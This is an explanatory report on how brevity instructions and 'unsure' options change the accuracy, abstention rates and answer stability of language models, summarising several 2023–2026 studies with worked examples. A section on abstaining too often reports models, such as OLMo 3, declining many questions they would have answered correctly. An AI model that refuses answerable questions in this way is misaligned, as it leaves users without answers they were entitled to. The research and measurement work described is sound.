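ChatGPT also began with "yes" when it had no length limit, then tried to justify it, so brevity was not the only cause. The newer GPT-5 answered the mammoth question correctly but still failed when asked for a one-word answer to whether brachiosauruses had gone extinct by the Triassic period. It reliably answered "yes", although brachiosauruses did not appear until the later Jurassic. "No" is literally correct but could suggest that they were alive in the Triassic, so neither word corrects the misunderstanding.

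On a question with an ambiguous bird name, ChatGPT made fewer mistakes when the user replaced "answer succinctly" with "be wordy only if you have to", and it was always right when it began by pointing out the ambiguity. The user published no counts of repeated answers, so these results are anecdotal and don't give disagreement rates. If the wrong word is a self-consistent error, meaning one the model repeats across regenerations, removing the length limit might help more than regenerating the answer.

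### The same facts in short and long replies

A long reply can also be less accurate because the model has to supply more facts at once. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using a benchmark called SLAQ. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from very popular pages and half from rarely viewed ones, and prepared five factual questions about each. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question alone, in one sentence, and then answered all five in a single reply.

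In SLAQ, almost every model was more accurate when the questions came separately. In the combined replies, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. This is compatible with Phare's result, because SLAQ's longer replies had to answer more questions, while Phare's had more room to answer one. The SLAQ result supports asking for facts one at a time, but it does not test the instruction "be brief".

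The order of the questions may also explain part of the decline. A language model wrote the five questions for each topic, and it may have started with the best-known facts. Comparing the separate answers would test this, because they would show the same decline if the later facts were harder.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report that the short and long replies were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts. They call this alignment, but two different wrong answers count as aligned, so it does not measure how often the replies agree. For example, "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" count as aligned because both are wrong dates for an event that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. A model with 40% accuracy in each format would have 52% alignment even if its correctness in one format were unrelated to its correctness in the other.

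Two answers with the same meaning are either both right or both wrong, so the remaining 22% to 27% of facts seem to have received different answers. Some of these differences probably come from the judge, a Gemini model that disagreed with a human on 8.0% of short answers and 5.2% of long ones. If the human was always right and the judge's errors were independent, the true share of facts with one right and one wrong answer would be about 13% to 19%. The study used greedy decoding, so these are differences between prompts, not between regenerations.

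The researchers also describe a momentum effect. The chance of a correct answer rose to 57% after four correct answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves within a reply. A simpler explanation is that a run of correct answers usually means the model knows the topic well. If a model had 60% accuracy on half the topics and 20% on the others, and no answer affected the next, its accuracy would be about 60% after four correct answers and 24% after three wrong ones, very close to what they found.

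### How answer length distorts uncertainty scores

Some uncertainty scores change with the length of a reply even when the model's uncertainty about the fact stays the same. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it usually falls as the reply lengthens. Averaging over the tokens avoids this, but it can make long replies look too certain, because many of their words are predictable.

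Suppose a model is evenly divided between two answers, and a single token determines which one it gives. It might write that token alone or put it in a sentence with nine other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99:

| Reply | Probability of the whole reply | Average token probability (geometric) | True agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ten-token sentence | 0.46 | 0.92 | 50% |

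A tester who used average token probability would conclude that a one-word limit had made the model much less certain, but a tester who regenerated the answer would find no change in certainty.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found both distortions in real replies. When Llama 3.1 8B translated texts, summarised articles and solved mathematics problems, the probability of a whole reply suggested that longer replies were more doubtful, while averages over tokens suggested that they were less doubtful. Their correction fits a straight line to the relationship between length and uncertainty, then subtracts the value that the line predicts:

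corrected score = original score − (α × length + β)

Here α is the slope of the line and β is its starting value. With a slope of 0.02 and a starting value of 0.1, a five-token reply has a predicted uncertainty of 0.2 and a 30-token reply has 0.7. If their original scores were 0.3 and 0.8, both corrected scores would be 0.1.

Subtracting the whole trend can also remove useful information. Longer solutions to GSM8K problems were wrong more often, probably because harder problems need more steps. For tasks like this, Vashurin and colleagues use examples with known answers to estimate how quality changes with length, then add that part of the trend back to the score.

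Measuring agreement between samples does not require token probabilities, and the method was designed not to depend on answer length. However, Vashurin and colleagues note that the models used to compare meanings were often trained on short texts and become less reliable on long ones. This is another reason to compare long replies claim by claim.

The method for marking answers right or wrong can have its own length bias. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 on the version that balances precision and recall, because only one of its six words matches. Many studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so they would reject the full sentence.

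*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an uncertainty score rates long answers as doubtful and the marking method marks them as wrong, the score's AUROC rises even if it has detected no real errors. The researchers compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty under seven marking methods, using four models and four question sets. Scoring uncertainty by the number of words or characters in an answer looked competitive when they marked answers by word overlap, but came last when a language model judged correctness.

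The same bias could make a brevity instruction appear to improve accuracy. If a model always answers correctly, but in a sentence without the instruction and in one word with it, its accuracy as measured by ROUGE-L could rise from zero to 100%. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge because its ratings depended least on answer length and agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. They also advise checking the judge against human ratings for each new task, particularly if the same model helps produce the uncertainty score.

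## What an unsure option does to answers and their stability

An unsure option is a prompt line that permits or asks the model to say it does not know, such as "if in doubt, say 'unsure'". Whether it makes answers look more or less stable depends partly on how the tester counts "unsure" replies.

As with brevity, few experiments measured how much regenerated answers varied, so most of the conclusions about stability are inferences.

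### Counting abstentions

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An unsure option then turns 60% of its replies into "unsure", taking the same proportion from each answer, which leaves 0.16, 0.12 and 0.12. On a second, nearly stable question, the option takes 20%:

| | Scattered answers | Nearly stable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities without the option | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.05 |
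| Disagreement rate without the option | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Share of replies that become "unsure" | 60% | 20% |
| Disagreement rate with "unsure" counted as an answer | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Disagreement rate among committed answers | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Chance that two regenerations give conflicting committed answers | 11% | 6% |

A committed answer is a reply that gives a definite answer. If u is the probability of "unsure" and d is the disagreement rate among committed answers, then:

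overall disagreement rate = 2u(1 − u) + (1 − u)²d

The first term is the chance that exactly one of two replies is "unsure", and the second is the chance that both commit to answers that conflict. For the nearly stable question these are 0.32 and 0.06, so most of the apparent instability comes from switching between an answer and "unsure".

The overall rate can exaggerate the conflict because it counts a change from "1,611 metres" to "unsure", even though the two replies don't contradict each other. The last row of the table counts only real contradictions, but a model can lower that figure by abstaining more often. Testers should report it with coverage, the share of replies that give an answer.

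The example assumes that "unsure" replaces the same proportion of each answer. If it replaced only the two less common answers to the first question, the most common answer would be the only committed one left, and the disagreement rate among committed answers would fall from 0.66 to zero, whether or not that answer was right.

Abstentions also leave fewer answers to compare. If 60% of replies are "unsure", ten samples contain four committed answers on average. About 5% of the time they contain fewer than two, so the tester cannot calculate a disagreement rate. Collecting ten committed answers would take about 25 samples.

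Software must also recognise an abstention when the model does not use the exact word. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested two methods on 240 replies that a person and a Claude model had labelled as right, wrong or abstaining. A language model judge matched the final labels on 97.1% of replies. A simple rule that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence and compared answers with a list matched them on 83.8%. For one reasoning model, the two methods counted 20% and 1% of its replies as abstentions.

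Replies such as "I'm not sure, but it may be 1,611 metres" need their own scoring rule, because they give an answer that can conflict with other replies but also warn the reader that it may be wrong. A tester who counts them as abstentions will report lower coverage than one who counts them as committed answers.

### Errors that persist and errors the model doubts

Many studies count "I don't know" as an error like any other. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Twenty-three said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

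The researchers then tested the difference on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. Each question received one of three labels:

- a correctable error, if any of these replies was right;
- expressed uncertainty, if none was right but at least one expressed doubt;
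- a persistent error, if every reply was wrong and none expressed doubt.

They call the first a semantic illusion and the last a confabulation. A persistent error is not necessarily self-consistent, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time.

One version of the test used three instructions that asked for a short answer, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." The other version added a fourth instruction: "Give the most likely factual answer. If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table shows how this changed the labels, using ten paraphrases, and how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed each kind of error:

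| Label | Share of wrong answers, three instructions | Share with the fourth added | Missed by detectors, three instructions | Missed with the fourth added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Correctable error | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

An error is no longer labelled persistent if the model expresses doubt even once under any tested prompt, so the fall from 36% to 4% does not mean that the instruction would stop eight in nine persistent errors in ordinary use. With ten paraphrases and five decoding settings, the fourth instruction added 50 replies in which the model could express doubt. If each of these replies had an independent 5% chance of being "I don't know", 92% of the persistent errors would lose that label, but a user who asked once would still get a wrong answer 95% of the time.

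The second version of the test includes every reply from the first, so by definition the share of correctable errors cannot fall and the share of persistent errors cannot rise. The near-constant share of correctable errors, 62% to 64%, is therefore not evidence that an unsure option has no effect on them. A model might have said "I don't know" to many of those questions, and they would still have counted as correctable because a different prompt had produced the right answer.

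A correctable error may also take several rephrasings to correct. For a typical question with such an error, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so one rephrasing would usually produce another wrong answer.

The detectors received the original question without the fourth instruction. The rise in missed persistent errors from 34% to 50% therefore comes from the relabelling, which left only errors where the model never expressed uncertainty. In both versions, the detectors missed about 33% of persistent errors and expressed uncertainty combined. The 50% figure is also an average over methods that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

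Kim, Gal and colleagues also tested methods for correcting errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, but the others corrected almost none. This is some direct evidence that looking up the answer helps when a model is confidently wrong.

The main tests used models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models may express doubt on different questions, so the shares in the table should not be applied to current commercial systems.

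### Putting words of doubt into the answer

Another way to introduce doubt is to write the start of the answer for the model. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, did this with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They first collected a greedy answer to each question, then asked again with an opening phrase already in place and checked whether the answer stayed the same. These are the results on HotpotQA:

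| Opening phrase | Right answers that stayed the same | Wrong answers that stayed the same | Entropy of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.28 |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 88% | 45% | 0.46 |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it is" | 86% | 46% | 0.53 |
| "It must be" | 83% | 33% | 0.42 |
| "Undoubtedly it is" | 90% | 43% | 0.44 |

Right answers stayed the same after the prompt changed about twice as often as wrong ones did, so comparing the two replies helps detect errors with only one extra reply. But words of certainty in the prompt worked about as well as words of doubt, so the useful signal seems to come from changing the prompt, much as it would with a rephrased question, rather than from expressing doubt.

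The entropy column is one of the few direct measurements of how such a change affects variation between samples. Every phrase raised entropy, including the two that express certainty. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.22 to between 0.42 and 0.46, again with little difference between phrases of doubt and phrases of certainty. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the researchers' definition of entropy does not mention grouping answers by meaning, so some of the increase may come from different wordings of the same answer.

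The opening phrases also produced some unexpected abstentions. When the answer had to begin with "It must be", one reply was "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information." Testers who insert an opening phrase therefore need to count abstentions even when the phrase expresses confidence.

### Instructions with a confidence threshold

"If unsure" does not specify how unsure the model has to be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. They argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing, because a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

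Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero, where p is the model's chance of being right and t is the confidence threshold. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at 67%, so the penalty should be 3.

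Two later papers use different points but keep the same break-even. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give credit for abstaining instead of penalising mistakes, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a smaller reward and penalty. At a threshold of 75%, the three rules are:

| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
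|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

The third equals the first multiplied by 0.25 and differs from the second only by a constant of 0.75. All three reward the same decisions, but a model may respond differently to each wording.

The effect of a confidence threshold on stability would depend on whether the model's estimate of its own chance of being right varies across regenerations. If the estimate stayed the same, the model would either always answer a given question or always abstain, so the threshold would add no switching. If the estimate varied between 70% and 80%, a threshold of 75% would make the model switch between an answer and "I don't know". Questions with estimates near the threshold would then look less stable, even if the answers the model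 did give never changed.

### Whether models follow the threshold

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain but does not give it an accurate estimate of p. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading commercial models in their 2026 paper, and the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

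*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 four-option questions and confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%. A model whose confidence was below the threshold was supposed to reply "5", the option for getting help from another model. Moon reports that GPT-4o replied "5" on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule would never have abstained at that threshold.

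Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, abstained too rarely with the same wording. It abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that, so the researchers used a different wording for it. The same threshold in the prompt thus affected models differently.

Moon tested the effect of wording more systematically on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on several larger ones. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. Moon stated the rule at several thresholds, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained:

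| Model | No threshold | 50% | 90% | No threshold, extra line | 50%, extra line | 90%, extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed abstention with the extra line. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Models abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions. A model with a fixed estimate of its own accuracy could not do this while following the rule.

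Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. In a separate test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising the threshold barely changed how often it abstained on ordinary questions.

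Moon used greedy decoding, so these figures do not show how often a reply would change when regenerated. Suppose random samples had the same abstention rates. At 20% abstention, the chance that exactly one of two replies to the same question is an abstention could range from zero, if the model always abstains on the same fifth of the questions, to 32%, if every question has the same 20% chance of abstention. At 91% abstention, the maximum is 16%. A prompt that makes a model abstain almost every time can therefore make its replies more repeatable while giving the user far fewer answers.

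### Abstaining too often

Over-abstention means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. Moon's results allow a rough estimate of its size, because the models also answered every question under an instruction never to abstain. The table shows the results per 100 questions, averaged over the 12 versions, for a threshold of 50%:

| Method | Committed answers | Right | Wrong |
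|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to abstain | About 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Threshold with the extra line | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Threshold applied by separate software | 46 | 33 | 13 |

With the extra line, accuracy among committed answers rose from about 47% to 82%, but the user received only about an eighth as many right answers. OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at this threshold, and 32% of the answers it withheld, about 155, would have been right.

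In the last row, Moon adjusted the model's P(True) score using known answers to similar questions, and software then compared the adjusted score with the threshold. This kept more than five times as many right answers as the extra line did. But the method needs suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon based the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the method did worse than both the extra line and always abstaining.

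Earlier work found a smaller loss in a different setting. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open models questions with passages that did not always contain the answer. The models were much better at recognizing unanswerable questions when the prompt hinted that a question might be unanswerable. On Natural Questions, one model's score rose from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100. With the hint, exact matches on answerable questions fell by an average of 7.1%.

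A warning can also replace wrong answers with abstentions without producing more right ones. In *Intuitive or Dependent?*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) warned ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B that a supplied text might be misleading. The models chose the misleading answer less often and abstained more, with replies such as "I don't know", but their overall ability to pick the right answer barely changed.

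AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tests for the opposite failure, which is answering unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. According to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on such questions. A program that always replied "unsure" would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so a test of an unsure option also needs answerable ones to measure how many of them a model declines.

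Newer studies that Moon reviews suggest that over-abstention depends heavily on how the prompt presents the option to abstain. Zong and colleagues found in 2026 that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B answer very few questions. Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" choice to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. Here, a rise in "unsure" replies may result more from the added option than from the model's doubt about the fact.

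### "One word, or unsure"

Many users and developers combine brevity and abstention instructions, as in "Answer in one word, or say 'unsure'." This does not guarantee that the model will abstain when it lacks the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a prompt that asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and ended "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

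That prompt did not specify a reply for when the model did not know the answer. Some of Moon's results suggest that naming the reply may matter a great deal. With no threshold in the prompt, the 12 versions abstained on 4% of questions when given only the question, on 55% with "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", and on 54% with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

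Asking only for brevity had the opposite effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" lowered average abstention from 20% to 9%. Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain according to a stated threshold. At 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but with the same brevity line it answered 93% to 94%. A short format may lead a model to guess unless the prompt also offers a short way to abstain.

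These results do not fully separate the effects of the two instructions. Moon's combined line both restricts the format and names the abstention reply, and its wording differs from the permission line's. No test used the brevity line without a threshold. Brevity can also reduce accuracy, which is another reason to measure each instruction separately.

### A two-by-two test

A tester can separate the effects of a brevity instruction and an unsure option by asking the same model the same questions in four ways: with neither, with only the brevity instruction, with only the unsure option, and with both. The other wording and the settings should stay the same. If some answers are longer than one word, the brevity instruction should allow a short phrase, because otherwise the model may have to cut a correct answer short.

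Each question needs several regenerations under each prompt. The report should include coverage, the accuracy of committed answers, the number of correct answers out of all questions, and the disagreement rate among committed answers. The effect of brevity should be measured both with and without the unsure option. If the two effects differ, the instructions interact, and the effect of the combined prompt cannot be predicted from separate tests of each instruction.

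An invented example shows why the disagreement rate needs particular care. Of 100 questions, 60 are easy and have a disagreement rate of 0.10, while 40 are hard and have a rate of 0.60. Brevity raises these rates to 0.15 and 0.70. It also lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% on easy questions and from 40% to 30% on hard ones. The unsure option makes the model abstain every time on 30 of the hard questions and has no effect on the other 70:

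| Prompt | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy | Disagreement rate, questions answered | Disagreement rate, same 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Brevity | 100 | 63 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Unsure option | 70 | 58 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Both | 70 | 54 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the 70 questions that the model still answers under the combined instruction, disagreement rises from 0.17 to 0.23 and accuracy falls from 83% to 77%. If the tester compared only the overall figures for the first and last prompts, the instruction would seem to help, because disagreement falls from 0.30 to 0.23 and accuracy rises from 70% to 77%. That apparent improvement comes entirely from dropping hard questions.

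The tester can divide the change into two parts by starting with the answers to prompts that contain only the question. Restricting those answers to the 70 questions lowers the disagreement rate from 0.30 to 0.17, a fall of 0.13 due to the choice of questions. Switching to the combined prompt on the same questions raises the rate by 0.06 to 0.23, for an overall fall of 0.07.

Real models may abstain in some regenerations of a question and answer in others, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The tester can still compare questions that have at least two committed answers under every prompt, but these will tend to be easier than the full set. Within a question, the unsure option may also remove some answers more often than others, as in the earlier example where only the most common answer remained. Comparing the full distribution of answers under each prompt, including "unsure",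 will show this.

High abstention can leave too little data for any comparison. Suppose a tester draws two replies to each of 1,000 questions and only 9% of the replies are committed. If the model always answers the same 90 questions, there are 90 pairs of committed answers. If every question has the same 9% chance of an answer on each attempt, there are only about eight. The tester can run a small pilot to estimate how many committed pairs each prompt produces, and then choose the number of questions and samples for the main test.
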